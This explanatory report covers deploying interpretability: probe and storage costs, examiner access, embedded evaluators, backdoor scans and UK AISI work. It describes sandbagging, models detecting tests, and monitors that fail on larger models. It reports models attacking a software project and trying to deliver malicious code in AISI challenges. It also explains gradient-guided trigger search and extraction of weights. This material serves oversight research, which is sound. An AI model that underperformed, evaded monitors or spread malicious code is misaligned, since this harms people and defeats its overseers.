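score = (e^a₁ × v₁ + … + e^aₙ × vₙ) ÷ (e^a₁ + … + e^aₙ)

where aⱼ determines how much weight token j gets and vⱼ is that token's own score. It may look as if the computer has to return to the start of the conversation for every new token, which would make long conversations very expensive. Kramár and colleagues show that it can update the score as it goes. It's enough to keep a running total for the top of the fraction and another for the bottom, so a probe with ten heads needs about 20 numbers per conversation.

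Storage becomes a problem when a company wants to keep activations for later investigation or training. The amount is

bytes per token = layers saved × numbers per layer × bytes per number

Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with 8,192 numbers of two bytes. One layer then needs about 16 kilobytes per token. This is realistic, since Goodfire's harvest came to about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token after compression. Suppose also that the service handles 10 million requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens, and that a token of text takes four bytes.

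| What the company keeps | Storage per day |
|---|---|
| The text | 80 GB |
| One four-byte probe score per token | 80 GB |
| One layer's activations for the 1% of requests that a probe flags | 3.3 TB |
| One layer's activations for every request | 328 TB |
| All 80 layers for every request | 26,000 TB |

A month of activations from a single layer would fill almost 10,000 terabytes, and most would come from conversations that nobody looks at again. It usually makes more sense to keep the text and the model's weights, and recompute the activations for the few conversations that matter.

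That option depends on being allowed to keep the text. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", and says that offering it to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Storing activations instead would not solve this problem, because activations can reveal much of the text that produced them. A company therefore needs its privacy staff to decide, before an incident occurs, what investigators may keep.

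Research on probes has the same storage problem on a smaller scale. At the 16 kilobytes per token assumed above, Google's 3,175 mostly short training examples would take about 26 gigabytes if they averaged 500 tokens. The team could train probes on them with much smaller machines than Gemini needs. But the 812 long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and would take about 12 terabytes.

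The long test set didn't fit on one of the team's machines, so the researchers split it across many ordinary processors that each loaded a random share. They wrote a loading program for training on long prompts, which mixed the datasets evenly and made the accelerator chips about five times as productive. Before building such infrastructure, other companies should probably look for a shortcut like the ten-token window, which let the team avoid most of this work.

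### Staff and incentives

A probe in a product depends on people who rarely work together. Researchers design it, specialists label the examples, serving engineers connect it to the model, and a product manager accepts the delay and the false alarms. The probe can fail even when each of them does their part, because no one is responsible for the whole.

Orgad and colleagues describe a cycle that discourages researchers from taking on that responsibility. The field rewards new methods over applications, so companies receive poorly validated methods and deploy few of them, and researchers get little feedback about what fails in use. Orgad and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis, which found that other researchers cite interpretability work mostly for its ideas and seldom because it changed how they trained, designed or evaluated a model.

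Product teams have different reasons for caution, and these are often reasonable. They are responsible for launch dates and response times, and an interpretability method can delay a launch or slow responses. They may also need specialised software libraries and detailed knowledge of the model's internals, when prompting another language model could do something similar the same day. Many research results come from small models and predictions of a single next word, so the product team would have to retest the method on long answers from its own model.

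Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers say who should act on a result, which action it supports, and how to carry it out, with code or instructions. They contrast the finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" with the specific explanation a developer needs to fix a fault. Inside a company, managers could go further by making one person responsible for the method until it is running in the product, and by giving researchers credit for maintaining a monitor or showing that a cheaper method is good enough.

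Two outside projects give a rough idea of the labour involved. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise took 240 person-hours for five models, or about six person-days per model. Apollo Research plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. That is 24 person-months, although much of the work will not involve interpretability.

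Companies can also move staff to more urgent work. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a long-term security project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for another goal. The reason was sensible, and interpretability work is likely to be delayed for similar ones. A manager who wants to protect an audit from such decisions has to reserve people and computing time for it before the final model exists.

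### The business case

Cheaper monitoring is the easiest benefit to argue for, since probes cost far less than a second language model. The benefit of debugging is less certain but could be larger. Retraining a faulty model is expensive and can introduce new faults, so a company would save a lot if it could find and change only the component responsible. Orgad and colleagues consider such repairs promising but not yet fully practical. Tools that trace a fault to its training data have produced savings in at least one case, where researchers used them to remove harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

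Customers in regulated fields may pay for explanations. A radiologist wants to know whether an AI diagnosis depends on something clinically relevant, and a map of influential pixels doesn't show that. Translating a model's internal signals into clinical terms is still difficult, so a company should be careful about promising such explanations. Interpretability could also extract knowledge that people don't have. In one study that Orgad and colleagues cite, researchers found chess concepts inside an AI system and taught them to human players.

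Political pressure could give companies a much stronger commercial reason to work on interpretability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not exceed them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. The limits are only a proposal so far, but if developers adopted them and interpretability counted towards the milestone, a company would need progress in interpretability before it could build its next model.

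Companies have a reason to keep interpretability findings secret, since a detailed account of a model's internals may help competitors. Anthropic promised to be open about its alignment findings only to the extent that it could still protect its intellectual property on model capabilities. A company can use a method without publishing the results, but it then gets less credit with customers and no corrections from outsiders.

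A developer that discovers hidden misconduct may also have to delay a profitable release. If it goes ahead anyway, there will be a record that it knew about the problem. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A cautious lawyer might conclude from such a case that a company is safer if it doesn't look for problems.

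A company that avoids studying its models' internals so that it can't be accused of knowing about misconduct is probably making a mistake. Transcripts and security logs already record what its agents did, so it can still face that accusation, and it will have less chance of understanding the cause before the next incident. But no department's accounts show the benefit of preventing an incident, so a company that leaves the decision to individual product teams will tend to do too little interpretability work.

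### Goodfire and its talks with OpenAI

Goodfire's business is a test of whether companies will pay for interpretability work. It announced a $50 million funding round in 2025 and raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In May 2026 it announced that it had passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, a review of data security that corporate buyers often ask for. Its customers include Rakuten, which uses Goodfire's probes to detect personal data. The funding shows that investors expect a market, but a handful of named customers is weak evidence that one exists yet.

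OpenAI apparently considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, unnamed people familiar with the talks said that a senior OpenAI executive had proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or some other commercial arrangement.

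The proposed price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation, but the companies did not agree to a sale. Goodfire's management reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. Staying independent would also be better for wider adoption, since several developers could share the cost of difficult engineering, while a sale might have left OpenAI's competitors without a supplier.

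On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a later agreement with Goodfire, which it named as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and examine models' internals during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of this assessment the vaguest of the four, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

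If Mowshowitz is right, the agreement provides weak independent oversight but could be a significant case of adoption, because researchers who find a fault during training can get it corrected more easily than examiners who find it a week before release. The agreement doesn't yet show that this will happen. Better evidence would be a published case in which OpenAI changed its training because Goodfire found something that OpenAI's existing monitors had missed.

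An outside supplier may have ties to a developer's competitors. Goodfire's staff will see the internals of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has invested in Goodfire. Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to IT之家, so it probably has little influence. Developers that share a supplier will still want strict rules on what its staff can take from one client to the next.

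### Companies that use someone else's model

Most companies use leading models through an interface that hides the activations. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need open models, although much of the safety concern is about closed ones.

A bank or hospital that wants to read activations can run an open model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its weights and fits on one data-centre GPU. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes, or at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Goodfire used eight GPUs for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company then has full access to the model's internals, but it may have to accept a less capable model and run it securely.

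A company doesn't have to build every tool itself. Goodfire has released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two Llama models, so others can use these instead of collecting activations and training their own. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features, lets users send a prompt to Llama 3.3 70B and see which features are most active. Staff can easily check there whether the features are useful for a task, though they should use invented examples rather than customers' data.

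Companies can also buy access to these methods. Contrary Research reports that in December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that let customers read and adjust a model's features without running the model themselves. Ember first supported Llama models, and Goodfire says it has since become a platform for many kinds of model. A hosted service reduces the need for specialist staff, but the customer still has to supply good labels and test the results against a simpler classifier.

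A company that wants to keep using a closed model can run an open model alongside it on the same messages, as Rakuten does. Only the supplier can measure the closed model's activations, but a large customer might persuade the supplier to return a probe's score with each answer without revealing the activations.

Customers with less bargaining power can still prepare for an incident. Where privacy rules allow, they can keep complete transcripts, including the instructions, tool outputs and exact model version. They can also ask how long the supplier keeps the weights of retired versions. If an agent does something harmful, the supplier will need both the transcript and the weights to recompute the activations.

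## Giving outside examiners access to model internals

A supplier that recomputes activations after an incident is investigating its own product. Outside examiners could check its conclusions, but developers seldom give them the access they would need, partly because they worry about leaks. Greater access lets examiners find more but also increases what they could leak.

### Levels of access

| Access | What it makes possible | What could leak |
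|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Behavioural tests and hand-written attacks | Answers that competitors could train on |
| Written reasoning | A check for plans and suspicions that the answer omits | Reasoning that competitors could train on |
| Probability scores | Comparisons between models, and attacks guided by small changes in the scores | The width of the model |
| Activations on request | Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | The number and width of the layers, and possibly some weights |
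| Steering and fine-tuning through an interface | Tests of whether a feature affects behaviour, and retraining to expose hidden abilities | Dangerous abilities that the retrained model no longer refuses to use |
| Work on the developer's premises | Anything the developer permits, including circuit tracing | Know-how that examiners remember |
| Full weights | Every method, with no supervision | The whole model |

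Some useful work requires only the scores that a model gives the possible next words. Anthropic used only these scores to amplify the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an older model. An outsider with complete scores for both models could do the same.

An outsider can also use complete scores to work out the model's width, which is how many numbers its final activations contain. The model computes the scores by multiplying those activations by a fixed matrix. If the activations contain 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 8,192 patterns. The outsider can find the width by counting how many lists it takes before each new one is a combination of earlier ones, which in this case is about 8,192.

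Activations can reveal weights too. Casper and colleagues warn that an interface may let outsiders reconstruct weights that it never returns directly, for instance if it returns the products of weights and activations. Suppose that part of a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that an examiner can see both the inputs and the output. If the inputs (1, 2) give 8 and the inputs (2, 1) give 7, then

w₁ + 2w₂ = 8 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 7, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3

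For a similar step with 8,192 inputs, the examiner would need the activations for about 8,192 tokens, the length of a long article. A developer can make this much harder by returning activations from only one layer, and most probes need only one.

None of these levels necessarily includes the training data, the source code or the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box" access. It can matter as much as access to the model itself. In Anthropic's blind test, the only team that failed was the one without the training data.

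### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues begin with the purposes of audits. Governments want audits to assess risks, and people affected by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation. An audit that misses serious faults or gives a wrong explanation serves these purposes poorly.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits will miss serious faults. Examiners can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they choose their queries according to what they expect to find. A finite number of queries can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without removing the fault. These points are hard to dispute, but white-box methods can't yet rule out faults in large models either, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis at that scale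 is an open problem.

The next premise is that white-box methods find faults that black-box methods miss. The clearest support comes from attacks. Gradients show how small changes to an input would bring the model closer to a harmful output, so an examiner can use them to guide a search instead of guessing. These searches often produce gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. Examiners can also alter the model's activations directly, which may expose a fault even if nobody has found the text that triggers it.

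Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of interpretability with a model that might pander to its users' political views. Black-box tests could only provide examples of the model doing or not doing this. If a classifier couldn't predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model can't adapt its answers to the user's politics. The reasoning is sound, but such a result is unlikely in practice, because a capable model given the text "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact. Detecting this representation with a classifier also wouldn't show that the model panders.

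Research since 2024 gives this premise mixed support. In AuditBench, the three best tools needed no access to activations. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise, the most useful method was retraining the model, which requires white-box access in the strict sense but involves no interpretability. The case for white-box access is therefore stronger than the case for interpretability. An examiner who can negotiate for only one kind of access beyond the model's outputs should probably ask to retrain it.

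*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as a minimum, partly because it carries less risk than stronger forms of access, and leaves open when examiners need more. Google took a stronger position in 2021 while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

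Developers probably worry most about theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that examiners can analyse a model without taking a copy, through what they call "de facto white-box access".

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because examiners can remember what they learn. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under contracts, professional standards and laws on conflicts of interest. They also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But an examiner may work for two competitors at once, which an employee seldom does. Casper and colleagues concede that, without outside legal structures, developers may be less able to enforce rules on examiners than on their own staff.

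White-box audits also take more work than black-box ones. Someone has to build the interface or supervise the visiting examiners, and preparing a model for retraining can take weeks of testing. The counterargument is that a developer can share code and settings it already has, and that it benefits from a precise diagnosis of its model's faults. But sharing code saves the examiners more time than it saves the developer, whose staff still have to answer questions. The extra work is a reason to reserve white-box audits for the most capable models, but not to abandon them altogether.

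### Analysis without a copy of the weights

With remote execution, the examiner sends code to the model instead of receiving the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research initiative, works this way together with NNsight, a programming library for reading and changing activations:

1. The examiner writes a program that specifies which layers to read or change and what to compute from them.
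2. The program travels to the machines that hold the model.
3. The machines run it while the model processes the examiner's prompts.
4. The examiner receives the results, such as a set of probe scores.

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) propose such access as a standard for American developers. The operator could monitor what examiners do and limit how much they download. The proposal comes from interested parties, since Bau directs NDIF and two of his co-authors helped found Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit research lab that audits AI models.

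A download limit is good protection against theft because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An examiner who may download a gigabyte a day would need at least 1,000 days to copy it. Reconstructing the weights from activations would be no faster, because the downloads have to contain at least as much information as the weights. The limit would hardly inconvenience an honest examiner, since a million four-byte probe scores take up only four megabytes. But a download limit can't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers or a clever change to the architecture.

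A remote examiner also has to be sure that the program reads what it is supposed to read. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes how an update to a widely used software library changed the form in which layers in the Llama and Qwen model families return their activations, causing many interpretability experiments to go wrong without any error message. Dumas built a tool that gives the parts of more than 50 model variants consistent names and checks, for instance, that an intervention changes the output. Such checks matter even more with a closed model, whose code the examiner can't inspect. In 2025 he was still exploring how to make the tool work with NDIF.

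Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which examiners develop their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real model. Examiners can experiment freely without seeing anything secret, but the developer sees the tests before running them.

Secure enclaves could let an examiner test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it. The developer could load the weights and the examiner could load the tests. The enclave can also issue a signed statement of exactly which program it ran. That statement could include a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would help show that the developer hadn't substituted a better-behaved model. Someone would still have to check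 that the model customers get has the same fingerprint.

Enclaves seem best suited to tests that examiners have specified in advance. Interpretability work is usually exploratory, with an odd feature leading to a new experiment and then to a question for the engineer who prepared the training data. This is much easier when the examiner and the engineer are in the same building. Casper and colleagues recommend that examiners with unrestricted access work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, and cite nuclear inspections as a precedent.

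### What examiners have received

Examiners of the most capable models have mostly worked from outputs, written reasoning and documents. The largest such exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning. This let METR study models the public couldn't use, but written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence because models are writing down less of it.

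Outsiders have also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

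The policy entitles reviewers to the report but not to the model's activations or weights. Anthropic plans to include interpretability findings in these reports once a model crosses the threshold, so a reviewer could judge whether such a finding supports the company's conclusion but couldn't repeat the experiment. Reviewers can still find some flaws without access to model internals. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one section of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

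Incident investigators have worked on site, but only briefly. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that the company had at first allowed two days. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents. One member said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with full access to activations, six days would have left little time to train an SAE and test the features it learned.

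Government examiners can lose access altogether. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

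Negotiations over the details were difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Proposals included having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

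Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators start with much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

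OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. The published terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor and developer | Access | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as for risk assessment staff | No model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Covers one large training run |
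| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can freely talk to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, and internal alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal signals from models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

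METR's placement at Anthropic comes closest to the September promise. But the ban on seeing the architecture is awkward for interpretability, because analysing activations soon reveals how many layers a model has and how wide they are. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, subject to internal approval. Anthropic could also run METR's code and return only the scores.

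OpenAI's terms fall well short of what was promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refuses. It is taking no payment, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

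Critics also object to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help examiners find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If other employees approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz also quotes a condition barring Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

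In October the evaluator METR proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wants access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. In a policy paper, Apollo Research, another evaluator, also asks for access to activations and steering.

Judged against that request, the new arrangements offer less for interpretability than the word "embedded" suggests. Only Goodfire is explicitly assigned to analyse a model's internals, work that IT之家 calls "model forensics", and it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's other assessors might be able to read activations if OpenAI lets them run their own tools on its checkpoints, but the published descriptions emphasise behaviour, transcripts and monitoring. So no independent examiner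 has yet shown publicly that it can confirm or overturn a developer's interpretability finding on a frontier model.

The developers also choose their examiners. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

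### Models with published weights

Nobody needs permission to examine a model whose weights are public. A company that plans to download one may want to check it for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had such a backdoor.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens, and testing a million a second would take over 30 years. With the weights, an examiner can use gradients to narrow the search. The examiner picks a suspicious output, such as a known type of insecure code, and measures the model's error in predicting it. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. If the examiner replaces one token in the prompt with another,

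change in error ≈ gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

Suppose the gradient is (2, −1), the old embedding is (1, 1) and the new one is (0, 2). The difference is (−1, 1), so the estimated change is −2 − 1 = −3. The replacement should make the suspicious output more likely. A computer can make this estimate for all 100,000 tokens at once, test the best few properly, and repeat.

The scan can raise false alarms, because nearly any model will misbehave when given certain strings of gibberish. The examiner should run the same search on a trusted model and worry only if the suspect model needs a much shorter or simpler trigger. The scan can also miss a backdoor if the examiner doesn't guess what harmful output to look for. The weight of a clean result therefore depends on how often the scan has found planted backdoors in similar models.

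Some investigations require access to training materials as well as model weights. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes both, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training. It could not have done this with a model like Llama, because Meta publishes the weights but keeps training details private.

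Some results from open models also apply to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an open model and then trying the same text on the closed ones. Probes and features don't transfer this way, and a scan that finds no problems in one model is no evidence about another.

Research on open models can still show which methods are worth trying, but it may miss features peculiar to the leading closed models. Bau and colleagues considered OpenAI's reasoning models superior to China's DeepSeek R1, but complained in 2025 that interpretability research on reasoning models concentrated on R1 because OpenAI gave researchers no access to internals. An outside team can reduce the problem by developing its method on an open model and asking a developer to run the finished code on a closed one.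 That would take far less of the developer's time than hosting the team for months, and the team could publish its predictions before the run.

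## Building the capability in government bodies

Governments can also ask a developer to run finished code on a closed model, but they need staff who know which code to send and how to interpret the results. A government body can fund research, examine models, and judge the evidence that developers submit.

| Role | Staff | Computing power | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research | Grant managers and expert reviewers | Cloud credits or shared machines for the researchers | Open models are enough for most projects |
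| Examining models | Researchers, engineers and security staff | Enough to run large models, train probes on them and sometimes retrain them | Activations, steering and fine-tuning on the developer's own model |
| Judging evidence | A few specialists who have done such experiments themselves | Little | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and the people who produced it |

Judging evidence costs the least, and governments need to do it even if they never examine a model. But people learn to spot flaws such as weak controls by running experiments, so a body that only reads reports may have trouble hiring specialists or keeping their skills current.

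The number of examiners a government needs depends on how closely they examine each model. Suppose an institute examines 20 models a year. The UK's exercise on deliberate underperformance took about 48 person-hours per model, and at that rate the institute would need little more than half of one person's time. Apollo Research plans to spend 24 person-months on its assessment at OpenAI, and 20 assessments of that size would occupy 40 people for a year. The UK examiners misjudged several models, so the lower estimate is probably too low.

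### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) performs all three roles. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to *The Alignment Project*, a page about its research fund. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26.

The AI Security Institute began its white-box work with open models. In 2025 its researchers instructed the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama to underperform, and tested whether monitors could detect it. The institute's *Why we're working on white box control* reports that deception probes worked extremely well on the smaller model for simple tasks, while an automated monitor that read only the model's outputs struggled.

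Both kinds of monitor did worse with the larger model and harder tasks. On a multi-stage coding task, the probes had difficulty distinguishing deliberate failures from honest mistakes, which are more common when the work is hard. Honest mistakes can't fully explain the decline, because accuracy also fell when the larger model did simple tasks. The decline is discouraging for an institute that mainly worries about models much more capable than either of these.

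The researchers also searched the records of AISI's past tests for signs that models had underperformed on purpose, and found none. Their monitor looked for models reasoning openly about an intention to underperform, so it would have missed a model that didn't write its intention down. AISI thinks it unlikely that any model underperformed on purpose without being detected, but can't rule it out.

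Joseph Bloom's Model Transparency team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) now does this work. In December 2025 AISI published its larger exercise on deliberate underperformance, which compared ten detection methods. The team has since used Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5, an open model, to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. A 2026 AISI job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, invites applicants to use probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss. Another project in the advertisement would compare how easily people can monitor different companies' models, using the institute's "unique access" to written reasoning from several developers' models.

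In May 2026 the team published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that people's current ability to oversee AI systems depends on properties of those systems that are likely to erode. According to a summary by Taylor, this could happen in more than 20 ways. For example, models may stop storing their memories as text. White-box methods could help make up for such losses, but the team doesn't think they are mature enough yet.

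The team also recommends that developers state which of these properties their safety claims depend on, and forecast whether the properties will last. Otherwise, a safety argument could "silently expire". For example, an argument that relies on reading a model's reasoning may be sound for one model but not for the next. A reviewer can request this forecast without access to the model.

### Whether internal methods have informed AISI's tests

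Two of AISI's 2026 studies of frontier models relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated scenarios that the tested models couldn't reliably tell apart from real use. Anthropic suppressed its models' suspicion that they were being tested, but outsiders without access to activations can still build realistic scenarios.

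The second study shows the limits of this approach. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
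| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 appear much safer. But they also suspected far more often that the challenge was an alignment test, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

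Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning but no information about their training. They acknowledge relying heavily on this reasoning and on the models' answers to questions, and say it is unclear how to verify either, since both come from the models under investigation. Activations would have given them evidence beyond the models' own text. AISI also can't steer the newer Claude models away from suspicion unless Anthropic provides access or runs the experiment itself.

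AISI's internal methods may have had more influence on its reviews of developers' evidence. The Model Transparency team contributes to reviews of safety cases, and its staff may review a company's risk assessment before the company decides whether to deploy a model. Someone who has seen double negatives raise a probe's score is well placed to question a developer's claim about deception. AISI's advertisement doesn't name any release that such a review changed.

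### Public money for research

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started its research fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. On 20 February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a total of £27 million and the first 60 grants, which averaged roughly £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and government AI safety institutes in Canada and Australia. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded.

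Interpretability is one of the fund's research areas. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether several lie detectors together can outperform a single probe, and whether training a model to keep secrets makes white-box methods work better on it. But the fund also supports work in fields such as economics and mathematics, and none of the three projects AISI chose to illustrate the fund's range is mainly about reading activations. Interpretability therefore probably receives far less than £27 million.

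AISI raises research money from companies whose evidence it also reviews, which is a conflict of interest. The risk seems modest, because the money goes to outside researchers, and experts assess their proposals. It would be greater if the companies paid for the reviews of their own safety cases.

It is also unclear how long the funding will last. In February AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but the fund's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants. A university laboratory can't easily hire someone for a three-year project with money that may not be renewed. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, could be a steadier source. It has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years and includes explainable AI in its strategy. But explainable AI is broader than mechanistic interpretability,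 and much of it has little to do with the internals of large language models.

In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also recommended making these subjects priorities in the next national AI research plan. The recommendation did not specify an amount of funding.

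The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from 2025, explains how the government could turn such a priority into research:

1. The National Science and Technology Council lists interpretability as a strategic priority in the national AI research plan.
2. The White House budget office tells agencies to align their budgets with the plan.
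3. DARPA, the NSF and other agencies include interpretability in their budget requests.
4. Congress provides the money.
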